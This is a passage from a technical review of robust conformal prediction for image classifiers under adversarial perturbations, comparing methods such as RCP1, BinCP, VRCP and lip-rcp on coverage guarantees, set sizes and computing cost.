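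The order of events therefore matters for RCP1, unlike for methods that use exact bounds. With exact bounds, the robust set contained the true label at every point of the ball whenever the standard set for the clean image did. With RCP1, the set for a given v may well miss the label at some point in the ball, and the guarantee is only that an attacker who chooses a point before v is drawn will not hit such points too often.

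The guarantee also applies to each submission separately. An attacker who submits the same image repeatedly gets new noise every time. If the true label has a 90% chance of being in each set, the chance that at least one of ten sets leaves it out is 65%.

### Sets that change from run to run

The user sees the same randomness, because a label whose noisy score is at most q on 60% of draws is in the RCP1 set on only 60% of runs. BinCP would estimate that 60% from perhaps 150 copies, with a standard deviation of about four percentage points, and compare the estimate with a fixed requirement. It would therefore make the same decision almost every time unless the requirement were close to 60%. On CIFAR-10, Zargarbashi and colleagues found that set sizes for a given image varied considerably more with RCP1 than with BinCP.

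This variation doesn't lower coverage, because the proof already averages over it. But it makes individual sets harder to interpret, since two users with the same image and classifier can get different sets. If you run RCP1 several times and keep the smallest set, the guarantee no longer applies, because that set is more likely than a typical one to have left out the true label. Keeping every label that appears in any run preserves the guarantee but gives larger sets.

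### Other noise, other tasks

As in BinCP, other yes-or-no certificates can replace the Gaussian formula. Zargarbashi and colleagues adapt a general method for such certificates that Yang and colleagues published in 2020. For example, Laplace noise of scale λ protects against attacks limited in the ℓ1 norm. An attack of radius r can multiply the probability of a miss by at most e^(r/λ), as long as that probability stays below one half. At r = λ/2, a 10% miss rate can rise to at most 16.5%, so coverage is at least 83.5%.

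The only thing the proof uses about labels is whether the prediction set contains the true one, so it also holds when the model predicts a number and the set is an interval.

With a small change, the argument extends to errors that can be partial. In image segmentation, a model might mark the region of a street scene where cars could be, and the error is the share of car pixels outside that region. This share lies between 0 and 1, so the Gaussian bound for averages limits how far an attack can raise its expected value. Zargarbashi and colleagues tried this on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, with 100 calibration images, σ = 0.25 and r = 0.06. To keep the average error under attack to at most 15%, the user has to calibrate for about 10%. In their single run, this lowered the average share of car pixels missed from 14.0% to 8.3%. The marked region grew from 8.3% to 11.0% of the picture,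 while the cars took up 5.4%.

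## Can attacked calibration images or adversarial training replace a certificate?

A certificate has to allow for the worst point in the ball, even if no real attack would find it. A less cautious user can instead attack the calibration images and set the threshold from the resulting scores. If the attacker alters every test image in the same way, the n calibration images and the test image have all gone through the same process, so they are exchangeable again. The rank argument then guarantees coverage of at least 1 − α without any bound on the score.

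The sets can also be smaller than certified ones. In the running example, the certificate allowed for a rise of 0.20 in every score, which gave a threshold of 0.61. Suppose a real attack reaches that limit on only a few images, and the eighth smallest of the nine attacked scores is 0.52, so the threshold is 0.52. The attacked cat photograph, with HPS scores of 0.50 for cat, 0.55 for dog and 0.95 for fox, then gets the set {cat} instead of {cat, dog}.

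This is effectively the calibration-time method with a search instead of the proven upper bound s⁺. If the search found the maximum for every image, the guarantee would cover the whole ball, but the user can't tell whether the search found every maximum.

### The attacker moves second

The user must choose the calibration attack in advance, and the attacker can respond with a different method or a larger radius. With the threshold at 0.52, an attack that raised every score by the full 0.20 would remove all true labels with clean scores above 0.32 from the prediction sets. The certified threshold of 0.61 would keep true labels with clean scores up to 0.41.

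*Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* points out that the attack can also alter only a random subset of the images, as long as the process treats calibration and test images alike. A real attacker has no reason to treat them alike. Even a copy of the attacker's program may not be enough, because if the program adapts its attack to the user's threshold, the user would have to run it on the calibration images before the threshold exists.

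### One calibration strength for a range of attacks

Qian and Xing study what happens when the user has the right method but the wrong strength. Let r_cal and r_test be the radii of the calibration and test attacks. For small radii, their argument leads to

coverage ≈ 1 − α − (r_test − r_cal) × slope of the score × density of scores at q.

(The correction in their theorem is twice as large, because the difference between the radii enters one step of the proof twice.) A stronger calibration attack therefore raises coverage. Coverage stays within a tolerance β of the target as long as r_test differs from r_cal by at most β/(slope × density). Raising r_cal moves this range of test strengths but doesn't widen it.

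The formula assumes that the score changes almost linearly over the distances involved, that the density of scores is smooth, and that the attack follows the gradient exactly. It also omits higher-order terms without bounding their size at any radius, so it predicts coverage but does not guarantee it. Strictly, the conformal guarantee covers only one attack at one strength.

The experiments used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and MNIST (handwritten digits), all with a single-step ℓ∞ attack. Some networks were trained with adversarial training, which attacks each batch of training images and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. The table gives results for a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 with a calibration attack of 8/255 and a 90% coverage target.

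| Training attack | Coverage, test attack 2/255 | Coverage, test attack 8/255 | Coverage, test attack 14/255 | Average set size at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 93.0% | 89.3% | 85.2% | 7.97 |
| 4/255 | 93.6% | 90.7% | 86.1% | 4.38 |
| 8/255 | 91.3% | 91.4% | 89.9% | 2.71 |
| 12/255 | 70.7% | 90.0% | 92.0% | 1.11 |
| 16/255 | 67.1% | 90.3% | 94.1% | 1.46 |

The first two rows fit the theory. Qian and Xing suggest that a user with a 90% target might accept coverage from 87% to 93%. For the network trained at 4/255, a calibration attack of 8/255 kept coverage in that band for test attacks from 4/255 to 12/255. Doubling the calibration attack to 16/255 moved this range of test attacks to between 12/255 and 21/255, close to the predicted shift.

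In the last two rows, coverage instead rises as the test attack gets stronger. At a test strength of 2/255, coverage is about 20 points below the target, although the calibration attack was four times as strong. Calibrating on strongly attacked images therefore does not always protect against a weaker attack. A certificate for radius 8/255 could not fail in this way, because a ball of that radius contains every smaller ball around the same image. Qian and Xing give no results for unattacked test images, on which these two networks might do even worse.

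The single-step attack is a likely cause. A network trained only on images with large single-step alterations can learn to recognize the pattern they leave, which depends on the true label. It then does well on images with that pattern but badly when the pattern is faint. The very small prediction sets in these rows are therefore weak evidence of robustness to other attacks.

The results also vary between datasets. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 labels, the average set contained between 136 and 178 labels when the calibration and test attacks were both at 8/255 and the training attack was at most 12/255. Sets were larger with adversarial training at 8/255 than with no adversarial training. For one MNIST network, the tables show empty sets and zero coverage at every attack strength, even where the calibration and test attacks match. Exchangeability rules out zero coverage in the matched case,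 so the run presumably failed.

### What adversarial training adds

Liu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls and Promise of Conformal Inference Under Adversarial Attacks*, used stronger attacks, again on both calibration and test images. They first tested networks without adversarial training under a 100-step PGD attack of 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. Attacking the calibration images restored coverage, as exchangeability implies, but the sets were almost useless because they contained nearly every label on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On clean images, the same networks returned an average of 1.03 and 2.39 labels, respectively.

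They next trained ResNet-50 networks on images altered by ten-step PGD attacks of the same size. They tested the networks against AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks, using the APS score and a 90% coverage target. The table also shows the smallest sets from a modified training method described below. Coverage was above 91% in every case.

| Images | Labels | Accuracy under attack, adversarial training | Average set, adversarial training | Average set, modified training |
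|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 47.8% | 2.54 | 2.45 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 24.9% | 14.29 | 11.61 |
| Caltech-256 | 257 | 43.4% | 23.73 | 18.54 |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 200 | 23.3% | 17.75 | 16.47 |

Higher accuracy under attack did not always come with smaller prediction sets. On CIFAR-100, the MART variant raised accuracy from 24.9% to 27.4%, but the average set grew from 14.3 to 15.3 labels. Set size also depends on how low the true label ranks when the top-ranked label is wrong.

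The modified training, called AT-UR, therefore changes the loss in one or both of two ways. One adds a penalty of 0.3 times the entropy of the predictions,

−Σ p(y | x) log p(y | x),

where the sum runs over all labels. Entropy is high when a network spreads its probability over many labels, so the penalty pushes it to concentrate. The other change gives more weight to images whose true label ranks near the top but not first. With one of the settings and 100 labels, an image whose true label ranks third counts almost five times as much as one whose true label ranks first. Images whose true label ranks very low get little extra weight, since the network is unlikely to learn them anyway. AT-UR reduced top-label accuracy, which Liu and colleagues accept because the user receives a set.

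*Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) cites work by Liu and colleagues as evidence that adversarial training makes models less certain overall and so enlarges prediction sets even on clean images.

The coverage guarantee in these experiments applies only to the attack used on the calibration images. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that assuming a known attack is a limitation. Their CIFAR-100 results suggest that this assumption matters. The ordinary adversarially trained network needed an average of 14.3 labels per prediction set under AutoAttack but 23.8 under 100-step PGD. AutoAttack is the stronger test of accuracy, but it is designed only to make the top label wrong, while PGD keeps lowering the true label's probability. A user who calibrated with AutoAttack and then faced PGD would probably fall short of 90% coverage.

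As with RCT, the coverage guarantee comes from calibration, not training, so a user can combine adversarial training with a certificate.

### Attacks on set size

The coverage guarantee does not stop an attacker who wants larger sets instead of missed labels. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* introduces an attack of this kind called OPSA (optimal size attack). The attacker may not know the user's threshold, so OPSA compares every label with the true one. Let f_k be the network's raw output for label k and y the true label. OPSA searches the ball for the image with the largest value of

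Σₖ sigmoid((f_k − f_y)/T).

This is a smooth count of the labels that are at least as probable as the true one. The experiments used T = 1, so each wrong label k contributes p_k/(p_k + p_y), where p_k and p_y are the softmax probabilities of k and the true label y. The true label always contributes 1/2.

For the clean cat photograph, with probabilities of 0.70 for cat, 0.25 for dog and 0.05 for fox, the count is 0.83. Suppose two alterations both lower cat to 0.50. One raises only dog, to 0.45, and the count becomes 1.06. The other raises dog to 0.30 and fox to 0.20, and the count becomes 1.16. The two are equally good for an attack on cat's HPS score, but the second is better for OPSA because it brings more wrong labels close to cat.

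Both alterations would also push cat out of the set at the ordinary threshold of 0.41. In the experiments, coverage stayed close to 90% under OPSA only because the researchers attacked the calibration images too, which raised the threshold. The attack made the sets larger instead of reducing coverage.

Other attacks enlarge prediction sets nearly as much as OPSA in this setting. On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, a network trained against single-step attacks returned an average of 2.00 labels on clean images, 7.07 under 40-step PGD and 7.29 under OPSA. For TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that also penalizes differences between predictions on clean and attacked images, the averages were 1.51, 3.97 and 4.02.

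The defence, OPSA-AT, trains the network on images altered by OPSA and, like RCT, simulates calibration within each batch. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the average set size to 3.11 labels under OPSA and 3.24 under 40-step PGD. On CIFAR-100, its advantage over TRADES shrank to 32.1 labels against 32.3 under OPSA, and TRADES gave smaller sets under PGD, at 32.0 against 33.7. The researchers describe their training as attack-agnostic, but the coverage guarantee still holds only for the attack that altered the calibration images.

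### Preparing for a list of attacks

A defender who doesn't know which attack to expect can calibrate against several. Luo, Bao and colleagues (2024), in *Game-Theoretic Defenses for Robust Conformal Prediction Against Adversarial Attacks in Medical Imaging*, attack the calibration images with each method on a list, compute a threshold for each, and keep the largest. If the attacker uses method j, the threshold for j would give coverage of at least 1 − α. Using the largest threshold instead can only add labels to the prediction set, so coverage is still at least 1 − α for every method on the list.

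This covers an attacker who uses one method for all images, but not one who picks the most harmful method for each image. If two attacks each cause misses on a different 10% of images, an attacker who chooses between them image by image causes misses on 20%. To cover this attacker, the defender can give each calibration image its highest score under any listed attack and compute one threshold from these maxima. The calibration-time proof then holds with the list in place of the ball. Neither approach covers an attack outside the list.

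Luo and colleagues also choose which network to use. They treat the choice as a zero-sum game in which the attacker picks an attack to maximize the average set size and the defender picks a network to minimize it. Either side may choose at random with fixed probabilities. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own choice.

The experiments used three collections of small medical images: colon tissue, abdominal CT scans and kidney cells. The list contained five entries:

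- FGSM, the single-step attack,
- PGD,
- SPSA, which estimates the gradient from the model's outputs alone,
- CW, which looks for the smallest change that alters the top label,
- no attack.

The next table shows average set sizes on the CT scans, which have eleven classes, with APS and the largest threshold.

| Network trained against | FGSM | PGD | SPSA | CW | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
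| nothing | 9.58 | 8.93 | 9.46 | 9.34 | 5.01 |
| FGSM | 1.46 | 1.47 | 1.43 | 1.43 | 1.29 |
| PGD | 1.55 | 1.57 | 1.54 | 1.52 | 1.24 |
| SPSA | 1.50 | 1.51 | 1.50 | 1.47 | 1.34 |

If these were the only options, the defender would always use the network trained against FGSM. The attacker's best response is PGD, which gives 1.47 labels, and no other network does better against PGD. This fits Luo and colleagues' finding that a single robust network was often the best strategy in the full game, which also includes combinations of the networks.

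The sets in the lower rows may be small partly because the test is easy. In Luo and colleagues' setup, the attacker computes each alteration from an undefended network, and the defended network then receives the altered image. An attacker who knew the defended network could attack it directly and would probably do more harm.

Some of the coverage figures also conflict with the theorem. On clean CT scans, the network trained against PGD had 90.9% coverage with the threshold for clean images but 79.5% with the largest threshold. Both figures come from a variant of VRCP-I that uses the lowest score over sampled points instead of a verifier's bound. On the colon images, RSCP with an undefended network had 89.4% coverage under PGD with the matching threshold and 56.3% with the largest. A higher threshold cannot remove labels from a prediction set, so the experiments must have violated at least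 one of the theorem's conditions. Luo and colleagues attribute the first kind of failure to the small number of sampled points, but this does not explain why a higher threshold would lower coverage.

### When an empirical defence may be enough

Defenders of these methods can reply that the choice is often between an empirical guarantee and none. Certified sets can be too large to use, as when the baseline of Yan and colleagues returned every label, and many certificates require running the model repeatedly on each test image. Attacking 1,000 calibration images with 100 steps each takes 100,000 gradient calculations, but this happens only once, and each test image then needs a single run of the network.

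Attack size is now a better argument than computing time for going without a certificate, since RCP1 and lip-rcp also need only one run per test image. Liu and colleagues object that earlier work on robust conformal prediction used an ℓ2 radius of 0.125 on CIFAR images, while research on adversarial defences commonly uses 0.5, or 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. An ℓ2 ball needs a radius of about 1.74 to contain that ℓ∞ ball. To guarantee 90% coverage at this radius with σ = 0.5, RCP1 would need a nominal level of about 99.9999%, and about a million calibration images to get a finite threshold. VRCP works with the ℓ∞ norm directly, but its CIFAR-10 test used a radius of 0.001, about a thirtieth of 8/255.

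If a system's likely attackers use published tools at 8/255, coverage measured against those tools may therefore be more useful than a proof at a much smaller radius. It is less useful against someone who studies the system and designs a new attack. The main experiments in these four papers provide little evidence about that case, because each test attack used a method that had also altered the calibration images, although Qian and Xing varied its strength. A user who relies on attacked calibration images could get a more realistic estimate by keeping at least one strong attack out of calibration, aiming it directly at the deployed network's conformal score, and measuring coverage against it at several strengths, including zero.

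## How large and how costly are the guaranteed sets?

Published set sizes for the certified methods range from fewer than two labels to every label in the dataset. Much of that spread comes from differences in the radius and the network, so a set size is of little use for judging a method unless both are known.

The table lists average set sizes from four papers, all with a 90% coverage target. Jeary and colleagues tested VRCP and RSCP+ on the same ordinarily trained networks and measured coverage on images under a PGD attack. The other rows give coverage on clean images. Massena and colleagues report the lip-rcp results and the CAS result on ImageNet. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski report the BinCP results and the remaining CAS results, and Zargarbashi and colleagues report the RCP1 results.

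| Images | Method | Network | ℓ2 radius | Coverage | Labels per set | Network runs per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | lip-rcp | 1-Lipschitz VGG | 0.03 | 94.9% | 1.72 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | VRCP-I | small convolutional | 0.03 | 98.6% | 4.45 | 1, plus verifier |
| CIFAR-10 | VRCP-C | small convolutional | 0.03 | 99.5% | 5.02 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | RSCP+ with PTT | small convolutional | 0.03 | 98.3% | 8.36 | 1,024 |
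| CIFAR-10 | RSCP+ | small convolutional | 0.03 | 100% | 10 | 1,024 |
| CIFAR-10 | BinCP | noise-trained ResNet, σ = 0.12 | 0.06 | 94.2% | 1.48 | 2,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | CAS | noise-trained ResNet, σ = 0.12 | 0.06 | 95.0% | 1.58 | 2,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | RCP1 | noise-trained ResNet, σ = 0.25 | 0.06 | 93.6% | 2.16 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | BinCP | noise-trained ResNet, σ = 0.5 | 0.5 | 98.0% | 3.52 | 2,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | CAS | noise-trained ResNet, σ = 0.5 | 0.5 | 98.7% | 4.22 | 2,000 |
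| CIFAR-10 | RCP1 | noise-trained ResNet, σ = 0.5 | 0.5 | 99.0% | 5.30 | 1 |
| CIFAR-100 | VRCP-I | convolutional | 0.02 | 97.1% | 22.5 | 1, plus verifier |
| CIFAR-100 | RSCP+ with PTT | convolutional | 0.02 | 92.5% | 26.4 | 1,024 |
| Tiny ImageNet | VRCP-I | convolutional | 0.02 | 95.8% | 72.5 | 1, plus verifier |
| Tiny ImageNet | RSCP+ with PTT | convolutional | 0.02 | 93.1% | 90.6 | 1,024 |
| ImageNet | lip-rcp | 1-Lipschitz convolutional | 0.02 | 97.4% | 111 | 1 |
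| ImageNet | CAS | ordinary ResNet-50 | 0.02 | 100% | 1,000 | 1,024 |
| ImageNet | RCP1 | noise-trained ResNet-50, σ = 0.5 | 0.06 | 92.1% | 14.0 | 1 |
| ImageNet | RCP1 | noise-trained ResNet-50, σ = 0.5 | 0.25 | 96.4% | 34.0 | 1 |
| ImageNet | RCP1 | noise-trained ResNet-50, σ = 0.5 | 0.5 | 98.9% | 98.5 | 1 |

Without PTT or RCT, RSCP+ also returned every label on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. Yan and colleagues report that these two additions reduced set size by factors of up to 4.36 on CIFAR-10, 5.46 on CIFAR-100 and 16.9 on ImageNet, at radii of 0.125 for the CIFAR datasets and 0.25 for ImageNet. Because the baseline sets contain all the labels, each factor is the number of labels divided by the new set size. The smallest sets therefore averaged about 2.3 labels on CIFAR-10, 18 on CIFAR-100 and 59 on ImageNet, so the sets were largest on ImageNet even though the reduction factor was highest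 there. RCP1 averaged 34 labels on ImageNet at the same radius.

The PTT results also relied on many labelled images. Yan and colleagues used 5,250 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images for tuning and calibration. When Zargarbashi and Bojchevski repeated the comparison with about 380 labelled images, 2,000 noisy copies and a fix for tied scores, BinCP gave smaller sets than RSCP+ with PTT.

### What the radii mean

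Interpreting a radius requires knowing the pixel scale. Many networks first standardize the pixels, dividing them by a standard deviation of roughly 0.23, so a radius of 0.02 measured after that division would be less than 0.005 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. BinCP and RCP1 used pretrained networks from Cohen and colleagues, who measure distances on the scale from 0 to 1. Jeary and colleagues' attack moves in steps of 1/255, which fits that scale, and Massena and colleagues follow the same benchmark.

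A perturbation of length r, spread evenly over d pixel values, changes each value by r/√d. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so r = 0.25 allows a change of 0.0045 in each, slightly more than one brightness level in an 8-bit image (1/255). An ImageNet photograph at the usual 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the same radius allows a change of only about a sixth of a level in each.

An attacker who must submit an 8-bit file can't change a value by a sixth of a level, but can change fewer values by a full level. Changing m values by one level each gives an ℓ2 length of √m/255, so an attacker limited to radius r can change at most (255r)² values this way.

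| ℓ2 radius | Levels per value if spread evenly, CIFAR-10 | Levels per value if spread evenly, ImageNet | Most values that can change by one level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.013 | 26 |
| 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.020 | 58 |
| 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.16 | 4,064 (more than a CIFAR image has) |
| 0.5 | 2.30 | 0.33 | 16,256 (more than a CIFAR image has) |

The lip-rcp guarantee on ImageNet therefore covers an attacker who changes 26 of 150,528 values by one level. Rounding every value to the nearest level to store the photograph perturbs it more. If rounding errors are uniform, this moves an ImageNet image by an ℓ2 distance of about 0.44 and a CIFAR image by about 0.06. VRCP-I averaged 2.26 labels on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.001, which is too small to allow any change to an 8-bit file.

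At r = 0.02, PGD lowered the coverage of standard conformal prediction only slightly, from 90% to 89.0% on CIFAR-100 and 88.6% on Tiny ImageNet. To guard against every attack of that size, VRCP-I raised the average set size from 6.7 labels to 22.5 on CIFAR-100 and from 38.2 to 72.5 on Tiny ImageNet. These are large increases for protection against an attack that barely reduced coverage, though a stronger attack might reduce it more than PGD did.

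That changes at radii several times larger. An attack of length 0.125, about half an intensity level per pixel value on CIFAR-10, reduced an ordinary ResNet's coverage to 27%. The noise-based methods therefore still give usable sets at radii, from 0.12 to 0.5, where attacks seriously reduce an undefended classifier's coverage, even though a person would struggle to see the difference.

### Coverage above the target

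Most rows of the first table show coverage well above 90%. On clean images, this excess is one drawback of the guarantee, since the user doesn't know which images an attacker has altered and so has to enlarge every set.

Lip-rcp raises a single threshold for all images and labels, so its ImageNet sets are the ones that standard conformal prediction would return on the same network with a coverage target of about 97.4%. RCP1 chooses a stricter target directly. In both cases, robustness enlarges the sets by as much as the increase in target coverage does.

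Each additional percentage point of coverage enlarges the sets more than the one before. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, RCP1's average set grew from 2.68 to 2.94 labels as its clean coverage rose from 92.1% to 93.7%, or about 0.16 labels per point. From 98.0% to 99.0%, it grew by 0.80 labels. On ImageNet, the average set grew from 98 labels at 98.9% coverage to 275 at 99.8%, because the threshold must be loosened to include labels with increasingly poor scores.

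The coverage target has a similar effect. When Zargarbashi and Bojchevski raised it from 90% to 95%, with r = 0.25 and σ = 0.25, the average set grew from 2.39 to 3.30 labels for BinCP and from 2.79 to 6.75 for CAS. Methods that produce sets of similar size at 90% may therefore differ greatly at the coverage level a medical user would want.

### What the average hides

Zargarbashi and colleagues compare two hypothetical methods for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. One returns a single label for half the images and all 1,000 for the rest, so its average set has about 500 labels. The other always returns 100. The second method's sets are smaller on average but never much use, whereas the first gives a definite answer for half the images.

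A few very large sets pull the average size up, so they also report the share of small sets. For RCP1 at r = 0.25 on ImageNet, the average is 34 labels, but 43% of the sets have at most ten and 8% have at most one. At r = 0.5, the average is 98 labels, but a quarter of the sets still have at most ten.

The share of small sets can also mislead, because a method could return many small sets that miss the true label. It could still meet the marginal coverage target if its large sets almost always contained the true label. Zargarbashi and colleagues checked the coverage of the small sets separately and found it above the target.

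An average over random data splits also hides how much set size varies between splits. On CIFAR-100, Jeary and colleagues report average set sizes of 26.4 ± 9.7 labels for RSCP+ with PTT and 22.5 ± 0.1 for VRCP-I, with 95% confidence margins over 50 splits. They explain that PTT depends heavily on which images it uses for tuning, and that a bad draw leads to sets with every label. If every split gave either all 100 labels or sets of one typical size, the reported mean and margin imply that about one split in five gave all 100 and the others averaged about ten. PTT would then usually have given smaller sets than VRCP-I, despite its larger average, but a user with an unlucky tuning set would have got sets that ruled out no labels.

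### Runs of the network

BinCP can produce useful sets with about 150 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 image, compared with about 10,000 for earlier methods, but the smallest sets require more than 150. The next table combines results from the BinCP and RCP1 papers for CIFAR-10 with r = 0.25 and σ = 0.5. All the BinCP figures except the last were calculated by adding the published differences between the two methods to RCP1's set size.

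| Method | Noisy copies per image | Labels per set |
|---|---|---|
| BinCP | 40 | 9.9 |
| BinCP | 50 | 5.5 |
| BinCP | 100 | 4.2 |
| BinCP | 150 | 3.8 |
| BinCP | 200 | 3.5 |
| BinCP | 2,000 | 2.8 |
| RCP1 | 1 | 3.7 |

The jump between 50 and 40 copies comes from the confidence limits. With so few copies, even a label that passes the cutoff on none of them may have a true share large enough to meet the requirement, so BinCP has to include it.

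RCP1 needs no such limits, and at this radius its single run does about as well as 150 runs of BinCP, but it falls behind at larger radii. At r = 0.75, RCP1 had too few calibration images and returned all ten labels, while BinCP with 150 runs averaged about 5.9 labels. Zargarbashi and colleagues offer RCP1 for cases where 100 runs per image are infeasible, and do not claim that it beats BinCP when computing time is unlimited.

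In the ImageNet comparison of RCP1 and BinCP, a diffusion model with 552 million parameters removes the noise, and a transformer with 305 million then classifies the result. On an H100 graphics processor, RCP1 would take about 2 minutes 46 seconds for 5,000 images, while BinCP would need 128 noisy copies of each image and 5 hours 55 minutes to produce sets of similar size. Both times are scaled from one long run, assuming that running time grows in proportion to the number of copies, so their ratio is 128 by construction.

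In the ImageNet times logged by Zargarbashi and colleagues, one pass through this large pipeline took about as long as 160 passes through the ResNet-50. RCP1 on the pipeline therefore takes about as long as BinCP on the ResNet-50 with 160 copies. These times do not support their further claim that RCP1 on the pipeline needs considerably less computation than BinCP on a ResNet.

Verification took Jeary and colleagues about 0.5 seconds per image to bound the outputs of their CIFAR-10 network and 7.2 seconds for the larger CIFAR-100 network, while computing the noise-averaged scores took 0.09 seconds on either. VRCP-C verifies only the 4,500 calibration images, which comes to nine hours on CIFAR-100. On Tiny ImageNet they used the faster verifier, and verification took about as long as computing the noise-averaged scores.

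Lip-rcp adds computing time mostly during training. The Lipschitz constraint increased the training time of the Tiny ImageNet model by 9.6%, and that of a small test network by between 10% and 20%, depending on the batch size. After training, lip-rcp took 0.012 seconds per image on ImageNet, compared with 7.9 seconds for CAS with 1,024 copies.

### Lipschitz networks or noise?

Massena and colleagues conclude that their own method, lip-rcp, gives smaller sets than VRCP, CAS and RSCP+ with PTT. Zargarbashi and colleagues conclude that their own noise-based approach does better than lip-rcp and VRCP, even at the small radii where those two methods work.

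Massena and colleagues mostly tested the noise-based methods on networks trained without noise, to avoid the extra work of training with it. The effect of this choice depends on the noise level, which was low in their tests (σ = 0.04 at r = 0.02). But Zargarbashi and Bojchevski found that CAS is sensitive to a mismatch between the noise used in training and at test time. On CIFAR-10 with r = 0.06 and σ = 0.5, its sets averaged 2.8 labels when the network was trained at that noise level and included all ten when it was trained with half as much noise. BinCP's sets grew from 2.4 labels to 6.8. Massena and colleagues also tried a noise-trained ResNet on CIFAR-10 and still got all ten labels, but with only 64 noisy copies per image.

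The CAS result on ImageNet has another explanation, namely the method's error limits, which led to the same trivial sets when Zargarbashi and Bojchevski used a noise-trained network and 2,000 copies. The contrast between 111 labels and 1,000 is therefore evidence against CAS at that number of copies, and says little about noise in general. (The number of images was not the reason lip-rcp did well. CAS had only 500 images for calibration and testing together, but lip-rcp on 500 images still averaged 118.5 labels.)

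Zargarbashi and Bojchevski point out that BinCP's CIFAR-10 sets at r = 0.02 are less than half the size of VRCP's, but this comparison is also flawed, mainly because the two methods were tested on different networks. VRCP used a network small enough for a verifier, while BinCP used a 110-layer ResNet. The VRCP figure they use, 4.45 labels, was also for r = 0.03 rather than 0.02, though BinCP's sets were still smaller at r = 0.06, averaging 1.48 labels.

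In the small-radius comparison, Zargarbashi and colleagues tested RCP1 with an even stronger model, a transformer pretrained on ImageNet with 97.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and put a diffusion model in front of it to remove the noise. They compared the results with those the other two papers had reported for their own networks, one of which, a 1-Lipschitz network from Massena and colleagues, had 72.6% accuracy. A better classifier gives smaller sets under any method, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of the noise from that of the transformer.

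Results with ResNets are a closer match. On CIFAR-10, lip-rcp averaged 1.72 labels at r = 0.03, and RCP1 averaged 2.16 at twice that radius. BinCP did better than both, but it ran the network 2,000 times per image. On ImageNet, RCP1's sets had 14 labels at r = 0.06, while lip-rcp's had 111 at r = 0.02, and both methods run the network once per image. On present evidence, noise-based methods are the better choice for ImageNet, but it is undecided which approach is better for CIFAR-10 at very small radii. Massena and colleagues leave open whether lip-rcp can handle the larger radii at all.

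A fair test would give every method the same training images (including any used for pretraining), training time and computing time per test image, and let each use the best network it could make within those limits. Giving every method the same network would not be fair, because noise-based methods do best with noise training and lip-rcp requires a Lipschitz constraint. The calibration images, target and pixel scale should also be the same, and each noise-based method should choose σ on separate data for each radius instead of following the σ = 2r rule.

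Reporting each network's standard set size at the same target would help show how much of the robust set size comes from the network and how much from the bound. If a 1-Lipschitz network already returns large sets without any correction, a tighter bound will not help much. Applying both lip-rcp and RCP1 to a 1-Lipschitz network trained with noise would also compare the two bounds directly.

Even then, equal set sizes would not mean equal guarantees, because RCP1's guarantee depends on noise that the attacker cannot predict, while lip-rcp's guarantee does not.

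## What can be guaranteed when the attack does not fit the assumed ball, or when less than the worst case will do?

The certified bounds all assume that the attacker stays within a known radius in a known norm, that nobody has tampered with the calibration set, and that the test image, before the attack, came from the same distribution as the calibration images. A real attack may violate any of these assumptions.

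### Attacks outside the ball

If only the radius is wrong, coverage can decline gradually. Suppose a user of RCP1 calibrates for 90% coverage at radius r, but the attacker uses a larger radius r′. RCP1's lower bound on coverage then holds with r′ − r in place of r, so coverage is at least 78.3% if r′ − r is half of σ and at least 61.1% if it equals σ. But the user has to know r′ to compute this bound.

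Using the wrong norm can be much worse. If a 32 by 32 colour image is black on the left half and white on the right, moving the edge one pixel to the right changes 96 values from white to black, which is an ℓ2 distance of √96, or about 9.8. A certificate for radius 0.5 does not cover this change, even though the image looks almost the same.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give rotations and shifts as examples of changes that the usual norm balls leave out. They argue that certified defences may provide "more security theater than actual security", because someone who trusts a certificate may neglect other protection. They also note that a classifier's certificate only shows that the predicted label stays the same nearby, though that label may be wrong and the image may already have been attacked. They add that an attacker who can see the certificates learns where not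 to look for harmful changes.

One reply is that the proofs of robust coverage work for any set of permitted changes over which someone can bound the score, including sets not defined by a norm, such as adding or deleting words in a document. Rotations and most other realistic changes lack a good bound. A norm ball is also a reasonable minimum, since an attacker who can rotate an image can usually make small pixel changes too. Cullen and colleagues themselves accept that the guarantee holds against an attacker known to stay inside the certified ball.

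Their point about wrong labels is a weaker objection to conformal prediction. Calibration uses true labels, so robust coverage concerns the true label, and it holds whether or not the image has been attacked. It limits how often the sets are wrong but does not identify the attacked images. Seeing the certificates doesn't help an attacker who stays inside the ball, because the proofs with exact bounds already assume that the attacker knows the model and the threshold.

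### Tampered calibration data

An attacker who can alter the calibration set will try to lower its scores. This lowers the threshold q and shrinks the prediction sets, which then miss more true labels, even on clean test images.

If the attacker has changed at most j of the n calibration examples, using the (k + j)-th smallest score as the threshold instead of the k-th restores the coverage guarantee. At least k of the scores up to that point are untouched, so the clean threshold cannot be higher. In the nine-score example, allowing for one altered score raises the threshold from 0.41 to 0.72. By the same counting, each altered example can reduce average coverage by at most 1/(n + 1).

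This remedy assumes that the attacker could have given the altered examples any score. Zargarbashi and colleagues get a lower threshold by assuming a limit on the changes. In one version the attacker can change up to j labels, and in the other can move up to j images within a ball of radius r. They then compute the highest threshold that any clean calibration set consistent with the received one could have produced. The computation is a mixed-integer linear program, which takes a standard solver a few minutes.

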